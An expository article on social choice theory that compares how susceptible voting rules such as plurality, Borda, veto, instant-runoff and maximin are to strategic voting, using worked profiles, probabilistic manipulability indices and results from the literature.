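# Probabilistic measures of how susceptible voting rules are to manipulation

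## Voting rules, manipulation, and why frequency matters

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision. Its standard example is an election, and one of its standard problems is strategic voting, since a voter can sometimes get a winner they prefer by ranking the candidates dishonestly. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that every nontrivial voting rule that doesn't involve chance can be manipulated in this way. Mark Satterthwaite independently published the same result in 1975.

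Since no usable rule is immune to manipulation, researchers can only compare rules by how susceptible they are. *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2023) quotes the economist Prasanta Pattanaik, who remarked soon after the theorem appeared that the possibility of strategic voting need not cause much worry if it is very unlikely. To work out how likely it is, researchers have to make several decisions about what to measure, and these can change which rule looks best.

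### Eleven voters and six rules

A profile is the complete list of the voters' true rankings of the candidates. A voting rule takes one ranking from each voter and returns a single winner. A ballot is sincere if it matches the voter's true ranking. Here is a profile with eleven voters and three candidates:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | B | A | C |
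| 4 | A | C | B |
| 2 | C | A | B |

*Plurality* elects the candidate with the most first places. With sincere ballots B wins, with 5 first places against 4 for A and 2 for C. But six of the eleven voters prefer A to B, including the two whose favourite is C. If those two vote for A instead of C, who was not going to win, A wins 6–5 and they avoid B, the candidate they like least.

*Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (Durand, 2025) defines a rule as coalitionally manipulable at a profile if some other set of ballots gives a different winner and every voter who changed ballots prefers that new winner. The definition assumes that everyone else still votes sincerely, which is a real simplification. *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules* (Pritchard and Wilson, 2009) points out that nobody makes a counter-threat,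 so a manipulation that is possible in this sense need not survive as an equilibrium once the other voters also vote strategically.

Single-voter manipulation is the special case in which one voter acts alone. It does not occur in the example, because one C supporter who switches to A only brings A level with B at five votes each, and ties go against the manipulators in all the examples with eleven voters. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give a smaller example in which it does occur. Three voters have first choices a, b and c, and the rule is plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking. If everyone votes sincerely, the three candidates tie and a wins. If the third voter's ranking is c, b, a, that voter does better by voting for b, who then wins outright.

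The other common rules count the eleven ballots differently. The *Borda* rule gives a candidate 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and 0 for each last place (with m candidates, the scale runs from m − 1 down to 0). A wins with 15 points, against 10 for B and 8 for C. *Veto* elects the candidate with the fewest last places, which is again A, with none, against 5 for C and 6 for B.

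*Plurality with runoff*, also called the two-round system, holds a head-to-head contest between the two candidates with the most first places. A and B advance, and A wins 6–5. *Instant-runoff voting* repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers each of those ballots to its next remaining choice. C is eliminated, the two C ballots move to A, and A again wins 6–5. Apart from ties, the two rules can differ only when there are at least four candidates, because with three, both remove one candidate and then hold a majority vote between the other two.

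A *Condorcet winner* is a candidate whom a majority prefers to each other candidate. Here A is the Condorcet winner, beating B 6–5 and C 9–2. A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. *Maximin*, one such rule, scores each candidate by the votes they get in their worst head-to-head contest and elects the candidate with the highest score. A scores 6, B scores 5 and C scores 2, so A wins. Maximin is Condorcet-consistent because a Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes in every contest, while every other candidate gets less than half against the Condorcet winner.

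Five of the six rules elect A, and no coalition can manipulate any of those five at this profile. Under Borda, for instance, the five B supporters could move A from second place to last. If all five do, A falls to 10 points, but C rises to 13 and wins, which is the outcome they like least. If fewer do, A stays ahead of B.

The first profile alone is too little evidence to conclude that plurality is vulnerable to manipulation and the other rules are not. In a second profile, also with eleven voters, 5 rank A B C, 2 rank B A C, and 4 rank C B A. The table gives the sincere winner at each profile and the smallest number of voters who could profitably change the result.

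| Rule | 5 B A C, 4 A C B, 2 C A B | 5 A B C, 2 B A C, 4 C B A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | B wins; 2 voters can elect A | A wins; 4 voters can elect B |
| Borda | A wins; no manipulation | B wins; 2 voters can elect A |
| Veto | A wins; no manipulation | B wins; no manipulation |
| Plurality with runoff | A wins; no manipulation | A wins; 2 voters can elect B |
| Instant-runoff voting | A wins; no manipulation | A wins; 2 voters can elect B |
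| Maximin | A wins; no manipulation | B wins; 3 voters can elect A |

In the second profile, every rule except veto can be manipulated. Under instant-runoff voting, two C supporters rank B higher so that B survives the first elimination. Under maximin, three A supporters rank B last. C then beats B 7–4, which lowers B's worst score to 4, and A wins with 5. The result of testing a rule on just one of these profiles therefore depends on which profile is chosen.

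The two profiles also show that manipulation can improve or worsen the outcome. In the first, it replaces B, who loses both head-to-head contests, with the Condorcet winner. In the second, manipulation of maximin removes a Condorcet winner. Conitzer and Walsh acknowledge the argument that strategic plurality voting may produce the same winner as a runoff, but they reply that it does so only when voters' expectations happen to be right. A widely liked candidate can lose because everyone expects it, and the ballots then don't show the candidate's real support. Less informed voters also cast less effective ballots, and everybody spends effort on tactics. Most measures of manipulability record that an opportunity to manipulate exists, whether or not using it would do harm.

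### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves open

Suppose that a voting rule always elects exactly one winner without using chance, that voters may submit any strict ranking of the candidates, and that at least three candidates each win at some profile. Then either the rule is dictatorial, meaning that it elects the same voter's favourite among the possible winners at every profile, or some single voter can manipulate it at some profile.

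Dropping one of these conditions can make an immune rule possible. With only two candidates, majority rule is immune. Limiting the rankings voters can hold can also work. Suppose the candidates lie on a left–right line and every voter likes candidates less the further they are from that voter's favourite on either side. If the number of voters is odd, electing the median voter's favourite then gives nobody a reason to lie. Conitzer and Walsh note that this helps little in practice, since nobody can make voters' preferences fit the line. Randomness helps a little more, but Gibbard later showed that an immune random rule must be a lottery over rules that each either depend on at most one voter's ballot or allow at most two possible winners.

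For a non-dictatorial rule with three possible winners, the theorem guarantees at least one manipulable profile. Eleven voters and three candidates give 6¹¹, or 362,797,056, possible profiles. The theorem applies equally to a rule that a voter could manipulate at a handful of these profiles and to one that a voter could manipulate at 300 million. It also doesn't cover how large a group would be needed to manipulate the rule at the other profiles, or how much the manipulators would gain.

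### Hardness as a yes-or-no measure

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, responded to the theorem differently, suggesting that an opportunity to manipulate may do no damage if voters cannot work out how to use it. They framed manipulation as a computational problem: given everyone else's ballots and a favoured candidate c, is there a ballot that makes c win?

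For plurality, Borda and maximin, a greedy procedure quickly determines whether a successful ballot exists. It puts c first, then fills each following place with any remaining candidate who can go there without preventing c from winning. If no remaining candidate fits, no successful ballot exists. But the procedure fails for second-order Copeland, a relative of the tie-breaks used in chess tournaments. Copeland's method scores candidates by their head-to-head victories minus their defeats. The second-order version breaks ties by adding up the scores of the opponents each tied candidate has beaten, so moving a candidate on the ballot can indirectly change a rival's total. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that the manipulation question for this rule is NP-complete, which makes it one of a large class of problems with no known method that is fast on every instance. Bartholdi and Orlin proved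 in 1991 that instant-runoff voting is also NP-hard to manipulate, meaning at least as hard as the problems in that class.

NP-hardness is quite a coarse way to compare rules. It sorts them into only two classes, and one family of hard elections is enough to make a rule NP-hard to manipulate. The proof for second-order Copeland builds such a family by translating logic formulas into tournaments, with thirty filler candidates for every clause of the formula. Real elections need not resemble these. A lone manipulator has six possible ballots with three candidates and 120 with five, so trying them all is easy under any rule whose winner is easy to compute. The classification also depends on details of the set-up, such as the number of manipulators. Conitzer and Walsh report that Borda is easy for one manipulator to manipulate but NP-hard for two.

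Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged that their result is "weak exactly where the Gibbard-Satterthwaite and Gardenfors theorems are weak", since it shows that some manipulable elections are hard to manipulate but not how many. (Gärdenfors's theorem is a similar impossibility result for rules that allow ties.) Later researchers challenged the hardness defence by studying average rather than worst-case elections. Even if manipulation were hard in average elections, hardness measures the effort of finding a manipulation, so a rule could be hard to manipulate and still be manipulable at nearly every profile.

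### Who manipulates, and what to count

Pritchard and Wilson write that the question of which rule is least manipulable has no absolute answer, because it depends on how voters behave and on the measure used. Anyone who builds a probabilistic measure has to decide who may manipulate, what to count at each profile, and where the profiles come from.

The manipulators may be one voter, a coalition up to a fixed size, or a coalition of any size. The choice matters most in large electorates, where one voter can rarely change the result but a large coalition still can. It also matters whether the manipulators must prefer the new result. The margin of victory is the smallest number of voters who could change the winner by voting differently, whatever their preferences. In the first eleven-voter profile, the plurality margin is 1 because a single B supporter who switched to A would elect A. But no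 B supporter has a reason to switch, and the smallest coalition that would gain from changing its votes has two members.

The simplest measure is the share of profiles at which a manipulation exists. Other measures record how many voters the manipulation needs, or how much a voter should expect to gain from attempting it. These measures can rank rules differently. At the second profile above, plurality and instant-runoff voting can both be manipulated, so the first measure counts them as equally vulnerable there. But manipulating plurality takes four voters at that profile and manipulating instant-runoff voting takes only two, so plurality is more resistant by coalition size.

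### Where the electorates come from

A few researchers use real ballots, but most of the theory uses random electorates, and two models dominate it. Under *Impartial Culture*, each voter independently draws a ranking of the candidates, with all rankings equally likely. This model goes back to Georges-Théodule Guilbaud's 1952 work on cycles in majority voting. Under *Impartial Anonymous Culture*, which appeared in the 1970s, every tally is equally likely, where a tally records how many voters hold each ranking but not which voters hold it.

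The definitions give very different electorates, although they sound similar. Eleven voters ranking three candidates can produce 4,368 different tallies over the six possible rankings.

| Tally | Impartial Culture | Impartial Anonymous Culture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All eleven voters rank A B C | 1 in 362,797,056 | 1 in 4,368 |
| 5 B A C, 4 A C B, 2 C A B | about 1 in 52,000 | 1 in 4,368 |
| 1 voter ranks A B C, 2 hold each other ranking | about 1 in 291 | 1 in 4,368 |

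Under Impartial Culture, evenly spread tallies are more likely because many more profiles produce them. Only one profile has all eleven voters ranking A B C, whereas 1,247,400 profiles produce the tally in the last row.

*Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*, by Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, describes another way to see the difference, using an urn that starts with one slip for each possible ranking. If each voter in turn draws a slip and puts it back, the result is Impartial Culture. If each voter also adds one extra copy of the slip just drawn, the result is Impartial Anonymous Culture. Rankings drawn early then become more likely later, so the voters are no longer independent and lopsided electorates are common. With many candidates, the extra copies hardly matter and the two models produce similar elections. For example, eight candidates have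 40,320 possible rankings, so a hundred voters will seldom draw one of the added slips. The models differ most with few candidates and many voters, which is also where most of the exact results are.

Under Impartial Culture, elections with many voters are very close. Pritchard and Wilson show that under rules such as plurality and Borda, the candidates' average score grows in proportion to the number of voters, while the differences between candidates' scores grow only in proportion to its square root. With a million voters, the gaps are on the order of a thousand votes. Narrow margins make manipulation easier, and so does the lack of a Condorcet winner, which is more common under Impartial Culture than in realistic electorates. Pritchard and Wilson chose the model partly to concentrate on elections that are likely to be manipulable, though they warn that manipulable elections under another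 model might not resemble these.

Hardly anyone defends Impartial Culture as a description of real voters, but it is still the usual benchmark. Boehmer and colleagues surveyed experiments on ranked elections at three large artificial intelligence conferences and found that 54.6% of the papers used it and 16.2% used nothing else. A manipulation rate computed under Impartial Culture is best read as a rate for electorates with no shared opinion about the candidates. The Perturbed Culture adds some shared opinion by giving one ranking extra probability. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) uses this model to compare rules.

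## How often one voter can gain by misreporting

The most widely used measure of manipulability is the share of profiles at which some single voter can manipulate. With m candidates there are m! possible rankings, so n voters can produce (m!)ⁿ profiles. If d of these give at least one voter a profitable false ballot, the *Nitzan–Kelly index* of the rule is

NK = d / (m!)ⁿ

Each profile counts once, no matter how many voters could manipulate it. Impartial Culture makes all profiles equally likely, so the index equals the probability that at least one voter could manipulate a random election. Under any other model, the index is the same probability calculated with that model's distribution over profiles.

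The index is named after the economists Nitzan and Kelly. Nitzan (1985), in *The vulnerability of point-voting schemes to preference variation and strategic manipulation*, compared Borda, plurality and a scheme in which voters distribute points freely. Jerry Kelly worked on the measure from 1988. In *Almost all social choice rules are highly manipulable, but a few aren't*, Kelly (1993) preferred counting profiles to the alternatives because it gives a wide spread of values that researchers can calculate exactly. One alternative was to separate the rules under which a second voter can always deter a manipulator with a credible counter-threat, but nobody had found a manipulable rule that passed this test. Another was to rank rules by how far a manipulator must depart from the true ranking, since other voters may notice a big lie. That doesn't separate rules either, because every manipulable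 rule has a profile where swapping two neighbouring candidates is enough.

### Plurality with three voters

Take three voters, three candidates and plurality, with ties going to the alphabetically earliest candidate. There are 6³ = 216 profiles.

If two or three voters share a first choice, that candidate wins. Those voters can't gain by misreporting, and a third voter who disagrees can't change the result. A voter can therefore gain only if all three first choices differ. There are 3! = 6 ways to assign the first choices to the voters, and each voter can order the other two candidates in 2 ways, so there are 6 × 2³ = 48 such profiles.

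In all 48 profiles, A wins a three-way tie, as in Conitzer and Walsh's example. The A supporter cannot gain by misreporting. The C supporter gains by voting for B if their ranking is C B A, and the B supporter gains by voting for C if their ranking is B C A. So manipulation fails only when the B and C supporters both rank A second, which happens in a quarter of the profiles, or 12. The other 36 are manipulable, so the index is 36/216, or 1/6.

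Impartial Anonymous Culture gives equal weight to tallies instead of profiles. Three voters and six rankings produce 56 tallies. The 48 profiles with different first choices reduce to 8 tallies, 6 of which are manipulable, so the index drops to 6/56, or about 0.107. The two answers differ because some tallies stand for more profiles than others:

| Tally | Number of tallies | Profiles per tally |
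| --- | --- | --- |
| All three voters hold the same ranking | 6 | 1 |
| Two voters share a ranking and the third differs | 30 | 3 |
| All three voters hold different rankings | 20 | 6 |

Every manipulable tally is in the last row. Each has probability 6/216, or 1/36, under Impartial Culture but only 1/56 under Impartial Anonymous Culture, which puts more weight on electorates whose members agree. Aleskerov, Ivanov and colleagues (2015) calculated the index for three candidates and up to 10,000 voters, and also got lower values under Impartial Anonymous Culture than under Impartial Culture. Plurality had the highest index of the rules they tested. Nanson's method, which repeatedly drops the candidates with below-average Borda scores, had the lowest, and instant-runoff voting had an index nearly as low.

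### Is Borda especially manipulable?

The Borda rule has long had a reputation for encouraging strategic voting. Kelly retells a story in which critics told Borda that voters could gain by falsely ranking their favourite's strongest rival last, and he replied, "My scheme is only intended for honest men."

Nitzan's results only partly support the reputation. Nitzan studied two events under Impartial Culture. In the first, a change in a single voter's ballot changes the winner. In the second, it changes the winner to that voter's advantage. Both become more likely as candidates are added. Borda is always more prone than plurality to the first event, but it is reliably more prone to the second only when there are few voters. Nitzan also found that adding voters reduces manipulability only once the electorate is large enough.

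Later figures show all of this. Bednay, Moskalenko and Tasnádi (2018), in *Dictatorship versus manipulability*, reproduce index values for Impartial Culture with alphabetical tie-breaking:

| Voters | Plurality, 3 candidates | Borda, 3 candidates | Plurality, 4 candidates | Borda, 4 candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.236 | 0.294 | 0.512 |
| 4 | 0.185 | 0.310 | 0.325 | 0.500 |
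| 10 | 0.284 | 0.241 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| 100 | 0.139 | 0.083 | 0.187 | 0.153 |

With three or four voters, one voter can gain by misreporting clearly more often under Borda than under plurality. By ten voters, this happens more often under plurality, though only slightly when there are four candidates. Under both rules, the frequency eventually falls towards zero as the number of voters, n, grows. Baharad and Neeman showed that for Condorcet-consistent rules, the share of manipulable profiles among those with a Condorcet winner falls in proportion to 1/√n.

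Saari's *Susceptibility to manipulation* explains why Borda does better in larger electorates. He studied small groups that try to reverse the order of two candidates in the final result, and he treated every distribution of voters over the rankings as equally likely. With three candidates, Borda is the least susceptible of all the rules that give a fixed number of points for each place on the ballot, and plurality and veto are the most susceptible. A false Borda ballot can shift the gap between two candidates further than a false plurality ballot can, but a small group can only succeed at profiles close to a tie, and Borda has fewer of these. The second effect matters more when the manipulators are a tiny part of the electorate. Saari's result is therefore compatible with the high values for Borda in small committees, where one voter may be a third of the electorate. With four candidates,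 the least susceptible of these rules is no longer Borda but the one that gives a point to each voter's top two.

Kelly compared Borda with whole classes of rules rather than a few famous ones. With two voters and three candidates, there are 36 profiles. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates A B C and the other B A C. Under Borda, A and B tie on 3 points, and A wins the alphabetical tie-break. If the second voter reports B C A, A drops to 2 points and B wins. Kelly counted every such case and found that Borda is manipulable at 14 of the 36 profiles.

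With two voters and three candidates, a voting rule is a table that assigns a winner to each of the 36 possible preference profiles. About 1.5 × 10¹⁷ such tables have no dictator and let each candidate win in at least one profile. Kelly generated 50,000 of them at random and counted the manipulable profiles in each, then did the same for classes of rules with more desirable properties.

| Class of rules | Rules examined | Average number of manipulable profiles, out of 36 | Borda |
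| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No dictator, any candidate can win | 50,000 sampled | 30.9 | 14 |
| Also treats voters alike | 50,000 sampled | 30.6 | 14 |
| Also treats candidates alike | all 727 | 31.0 | 18 |
| Never elects a candidate when both voters prefer the same rival | 50,000 sampled | 16.5 | 14 |
| Moving the winner up a ballot never makes it lose | 1,000 sampled | 13.4 | 14 |

Borda's value is 18 in the third row because Kelly broke ties there by the first voter's ranking, since alphabetical tie-breaking favours A. Only one of the 50,000 rules in the first row did as well as Borda, but most of these rules pick winners without any regard to the ballots. Borda is about average among rules that respond sensibly to the ballots. Kelly could not prove that his method for the last row sampled all such rules evenly, so the slightly worse result for Borda there is not strong evidence against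 it.

The gap between Borda and arbitrary rules grows with a third voter. Borda is manipulable at 51 of the 216 profiles, while the least manipulable of another 50,000 random rules is manipulable at 184. Keeping two voters and adding a fourth candidate raises Borda's count steeply, to 348 of 576 profiles.

### What happens when candidates tie

Aleskerov and Kurbanov extended these calculations in 1999 to many more rules, breaking ties alphabetically. Ties are common in small electorates, and this method favours some candidates over others. A rule can instead return a set of tied winners, but then the researcher has to decide which sets a voter prefers.

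In the earlier plurality example, the three voters have different first choices, so without a tie-break all three candidates tie. A voter who ranks the candidates A B C can make B the sole winner by voting for B. Whether the voter gains depends on how they compare B alone with the tie. Under *leximin*, which compares the worst members of two sets first, the voter prefers B alone because the tie includes C. Under *leximax*, which compares the best members first, the voter prefers the tie because it includes A. All 48 profiles with different first choices are therefore manipulable under leximin, and the index is 48/216, or 0.222. Under leximax the index is zero.

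*An individual manipulability of positional voting rules* (Aleskerov, Karabekyan and colleagues, 2011) calculates the index for ten rules under each method. It checks every profile for three to five voters and uses random samples for larger electorates, up to 100 voters. The table gives some of the values for three candidates under Impartial Culture. The "A–Z" column uses alphabetical tie-breaking, and its values for these rules match the results of Aleskerov and Kurbanov. Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Coombs's rule works like instant-runoff voting but eliminates the candidate with the most last places.

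| Rule | A–Z, 3 voters | Leximin, 3 voters | Leximax, 3 voters | A–Z, 4 voters | Leximin, 4 voters | Leximax, 4 voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | 0.167 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Borda | 0.236 | 0.306 | 0.417 | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.403 |
| Veto | 0.264 | 0.111 | 0.611 | 0.276 | 0.296 | 0.296 |
| Instant-runoff voting | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.093 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
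| Black | 0.111 | 0.056 | 0.167 | 0.144 | 0.236 | 0.278 |
| Nanson | 0.111 | 0.056 | 0.167 | 0.144 | 0.236 | 0.278 |
| Coombs | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.500 | 0.222 | 0.278 | 0.278 |

With three voters, veto has a lower index than plurality under leximin but by far the highest index in the table under leximax. With four voters, instant-runoff voting has the lowest index under alphabetical tie-breaking but one of the higher ones under leximin. In electorates this small, the index therefore depends as much on how ties are broken as on the voting rule.

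The choice of method still matters in somewhat larger electorates, though less. For three candidates and 8, 14 or 20 voters, instant-runoff voting has the lowest index under every method that Aleskerov and colleagues tried, and for 16 voters Nanson's method does. At most other sizes up to 20, which voting rule has the lowest index depends on the method. The values also rise and fall in a regular pattern as voters are added, so a comparison at a single electorate size can mislead. The pattern repeats every two voters for Nanson's method, every three for veto and every six for instant-runoff voting, probably because ties depend on whether the number of voters is divisible by two or three.

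Some researchers do not assume that voters can compare every pair of sets. *On the bounds of weak manipulability of majoritarian aggregation procedures* (Aleskerov, Karabekyan and colleagues, 2019) gives a lower value for the index, which leaves out changes that a voter cannot compare, and an upper value, which includes them. It covers 13 rules based on head-to-head majorities, using a sample of a million profiles for each case. One rule elects the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group. With five candidates and 20 voters, the index for this rule could be anywhere from 0 to 0.78 under the most cautious assumption about preferences, while the range for one version of Copeland's method was only 0.65 to 0.67. A rule that often returns large sets of winners can look immune just because the assumptions don't specify how voters compare those sets.

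### How many false ballots pay, and how much

The Nitzan–Kelly index doesn't distinguish between a profile where one voter can gain from one false ballot and a profile where every voter can gain from several. Aleskerov and Kurbanov introduced further indices that do, and *Computing the Degree of Manipulability in the Case of Multiple Choice*, by Aleskerov, Karabekyan and colleagues, defines them.

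Each voter has m! − 1 false ballots. The *freedom of manipulation* is the share of these that leave the voter better off, averaged over all voters and profiles. Two other indices measure the gain by how many places the new winner is above the old one in the voter's true ranking. One uses the average gain over the false ballots that help the voter, and the other uses the largest gain. Both are then averaged over all voters and profiles, counting zero for voters who cannot manipulate. Another set of indices gives the share of profiles at which exactly one voter can manipulate, exactly two can, and so on. These shares add up to the Nitzan–Kelly index.

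The three-voter plurality example, with alphabetical tie-breaking, is small enough to calculate all of these measures by hand. The B supporter and the C supporter can each manipulate at 24 profiles, 12 of which are the same. In each case the voter has five false ballots, and the two that put their second choice first make that candidate win instead of their last choice, a gain of one place.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
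| --- | --- | --- |
| Nitzan–Kelly index | 36 / 216 | 0.167 |
| Exactly one voter can manipulate | 24 / 216 | 0.111 |
| Exactly two voters can manipulate | 12 / 216 | 0.056 |
| Share of false ballots that pay | 96 / (216 × 3 × 5) | 0.030 |
| Average gain, in places | 48 / (216 × 3) | 0.074 |
| Largest gain, in places | 48 / (216 × 3) | 0.074 |

So one profile in six is manipulable, but a voter who picked a false ballot at random would benefit only about 3% of the time. The gap is similar for other rules. For Nanson's method with three candidates and four voters, Aleskerov and colleagues (2011) found that 2.5% of false ballots benefit the voter, although about a quarter of profiles are manipulable.

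The two measures can also rank rules differently. With four voters and leximin comparisons, Nanson's method has a lower Nitzan–Kelly index than Coombs's rule (0.236 against 0.278), but Coombs's rule has the study's smallest share of false ballots that benefit the voter. With 14 to 20 voters, Nanson's method has the smallest share. This share is arguably more relevant than whether any such ballot exists when a voter doesn't know exactly how the others will vote.

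Smith (1999), in *Manipulability measures of common social choice functions*, estimated four measures from random samples with small numbers of voters and candidates. Two of them came from Aleskerov, and the political scientist Richard McKelvey proposed another, based on expected gains. Smith compared plurality and Borda with two rules based on head-to-head contests. One was the minimax set, a version of maximin that can return ties. The other was the uncovered set, which contains each candidate who either beats any given rival or beats someone who beats that rival. These two rules were relatively resistant whether the manipulator knew everything about the other voters or nothing. Borda was especially manipulable by a voter who knew everything. (Voters who have seen only a poll are an intermediate case, which needs separate measures.)

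Measures that count how many places a voter gains in their ranking treat every place as equally valuable, a weakness that Berker, Conitzer and colleagues point out in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (2026). A voter who gets their second choice instead of their last may benefit greatly or hardly care.

### Ignoring the names of voters and candidates

Impartial Anonymous Culture ignores which voter holds which ranking. The *Impartial Anonymous and Neutral Culture* also ignores which candidate is which. It puts two profiles in the same class if swapping ballots among voters and names among candidates turns one into the other, and it makes all classes equally likely. The argument for it is that a fair rule treats every profile in a class alike, so there is no reason to count the same situation many times.

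For three voters and three candidates, the 216 profiles form 10 classes. Alphabetical tie-breaking can't be used here because it treats candidates differently, but leximin can. Under plurality with leximin, the manipulable profiles are the 48 in which the voters have three different first choices. These form two classes, one of 36 profiles and one of 12, so the index is 2/10, or 0.2, compared with 0.222 under Impartial Culture.

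*The Difference Between Manipulability Indexes in IC and IANC Models* (Veselova, 2012) calculates the maximum possible difference between the two indexes for up to ten voters and ten candidates. The IANC index is lower than the IC index when the manipulable profiles belong mainly to large classes, and higher when they belong mainly to small ones. With more than two voters, the smallest class consists of the m! profiles in which all voters agree, where m is the number of candidates. If there are fewer voters than possible rankings, the largest classes each contain m! × n! profiles, where n is the number of voters.

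With six or more candidates, giving equal weight to classes of profiles produces almost the same result for any rule as giving equal weight to profiles. Six candidates can be ranked in 720 ways, so a group of ten voters will rarely include two with the same ranking, and nearly every profile belongs to a class of the largest size.

With three or four candidates, the difference can be large enough to change how the rules rank. Veselova calculated the index for plurality, Borda, Black's rule and two-candidate approval, which is the same as veto when there are three candidates. Under Impartial Culture and leximin, veto was the second least manipulable of the four. When she ignored names, it became the most manipulable, because its manipulable profiles often belong to small classes, while plurality became less manipulable relative to the other rules. Black's rule was the least manipulable under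 both models.

### A low index can mean a near-dictator

A dictatorship has a Nitzan–Kelly index of zero, since the dictator's top choice always wins and nobody else's ballot matters. This suggests that changing a dictatorship as little as possible is an easy way to get a low index.

Suppose three voters choose among A, B and C, and the third voter's favourite wins at every profile except one. There, the third voter ranks the candidates C B A, the other two both prefer B to C, and B wins. This exception makes the rule non-dictatorial, so some voter must be able to manipulate it. The third voter can make C win at the exceptional profile by reporting C A B. The first voter can manipulate at the two profiles that differ from the exceptional one only in how they rank A relative to B and C. By reporting their ranking from the exceptional profile, they make B win instead of C. The same is true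 of the second voter. That makes five manipulable profiles out of 216, an index of 0.023, compared with 0.236 for Borda. Five was the smallest number Kelly knew of for three voters and three candidates, and he printed a rule that achieves it to show how poor such rules are.

Kelly also found that rules exist at every index value between 5 and 216. A designer could therefore accept slightly more manipulability in exchange for a slightly better rule.

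Bednay and colleagues tried to measure the trade-off for ordinary rules. Their *non-dictatorship index* is the share of profiles at which a rule's winner differs from the favourite of the voter who gets their way most often. A higher value means that the rule is further from dictatorship. They estimated it from 1,000 random profiles for each case, under Impartial Culture. These are their results for three candidates and 100 voters:

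| Rule | Non-dictatorship index | Nitzan–Kelly index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | 0.583 | 0.139 |
| Borda | 0.587 | 0.083 |
| Veto | 0.605 | 0.128 |
| Copeland | 0.581 | 0.056 |
| Black | 0.585 | 0.065 |

Bednay and colleagues conclude that plurality does badly on both measures. The evidence on manipulability is fairly clear, but the evidence on dictatorship is weak because most differences in the middle column are smaller than the sampling error of about 0.016. If a rule treats all voters alike, the dictatorship index is the average share of voters whose favourite loses. Plurality elects the candidate with the most first places, so it minimises this share at every profile. It therefore scores badly because it gives more voters their first choice, even though no single voter has special power under it.

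Reverse plurality, which elects the candidate with the *fewest* first places, is at the other extreme. It has the highest non-dictatorship index of any rule that treats voters alike, and groups of voters can manipulate it at every profile. Bednay and colleagues accept that neither index is a sensible goal by itself. They doubt that rules should aim to minimise the number of manipulable profiles, because doing so leads towards dictatorship.

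A similar trade-off exists for the size of gains. Campbell and Kelly, cited by Berker and colleagues, measured a rule by the largest number of places any voter can gain at any profile. For a rule with no dictator and at least three possible winners, this maximum can be small only if one individual has a great deal of power over the result. This measure is therefore most useful for comparing rules that already treat voters equally.

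### Comparisons that need no model of the electorate

Every value of the index depends on a model of how voters' preferences arise. Saari proved that for any rule that gives fixed points for each place on the ballot, some distribution of preferences makes it the least susceptible of all such rules. For example, if nobody ranks C first and the contest is between A and B, plurality encourages sincere voting and veto is the worst choice, while the reverse is true if nobody ranks C last. In *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda*, Teplova and Ianovski add that most index values come from simulations with particular numbers of voters and candidates, so general claims about a rule are hard to justify.

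Pathak and Sönmez proposed a comparison in 2013 that avoids both problems. They were studying school admissions, where a mechanism assigns pupils to schools and families may gain by misreporting their preferences. They call one rule more manipulable than another if it is manipulable at every profile where the other is, and at some further profiles. This compares the sets of manipulable profiles instead of their sizes. A rule that is more manipulable in this sense has the higher Nitzan–Kelly index under any model that gives every profile positive probability.

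The method has worked well for admissions, but Teplova and Ianovski found that it can rank very few voting rules. A pair of three-voter profiles, again with alphabetical tie-breaking, shows why it fails for plurality and veto.

| Profile | Plurality | Veto |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three voters rank B A C | B wins; no manipulation | A wins a tie with B; any voter can elect B by ranking A last |
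| One voter each ranks A B C, B C A and C B A | A wins a three-way tie; the third voter can elect B | B wins; no manipulation |

Each rule is manipulable at a profile where the other is not, so neither set contains the other.

Teplova and Ianovski proved that no two k-approval rules are comparable, for any number of voters or candidates. These rules give one point to each of a voter's top k candidates. Plurality is 1-approval, and veto is k-approval with k one less than the number of candidates. They also studied *truncated Borda* rules, which give k points for first place, k − 1 for second and so on down to zero. With exactly two voters, a version that scores more places is more manipulable than one that scores fewer, as long as neither is the full Borda rule. With three or more voters, no two of these rules are comparable, and full Borda isn't comparable with any of the others even for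 two voters. Teplova and Ianovski conclude that the method is poorly suited to voting. The comparison must hold at every profile, and a single awkward tie is enough to make it fail.

Berker and colleagues instead measure how much power a lie gives a voter by comparing it with extra honest votes. The *manipulation leverage* of a rule is the number of honest copies of a voter's ballot needed to guarantee that voter a result at least as good as their best lie would, even if more copies are added. The definition covers the worst possible profile, so it requires no assumption about which profiles are likely.

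One of their examples has this form with 13 voters and four candidates:

| Voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | A B C D |
| 1 | D A B C |
| 3 | B C D A |
| 3 | C D A B |
| 5 | D C B A |

D wins under both Borda and instant-runoff voting, and under either rule the first voter can elect C by reporting C A B D. Under Borda, C trails D by 26 points to 27. Each extra honest copy of the first voter's ballot adds a point to C and none to D, so two extra copies elect C. Under instant-runoff voting, extra copies keep A in the count and don't help C directly. The first voter needs 12 extra copies, enough to give A an outright majority, to guarantee a result at least as good as electing C however ties are broken.

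With m candidates and n voters, Borda's leverage is m − 2, regardless of n. Plurality's is about n/2, maximin's is roughly n(m − 2)/(m − 1), and instant-runoff voting's is n − 1. With five candidates and 1,001 voters, the values are 3 for Borda, 500 for plurality, about 750 for maximin and 1,000 for instant-runoff voting. Berker and colleagues also proved that no rule can do better than Borda at every electorate size if it treats voters alike and gives every candidate some chance of winning.

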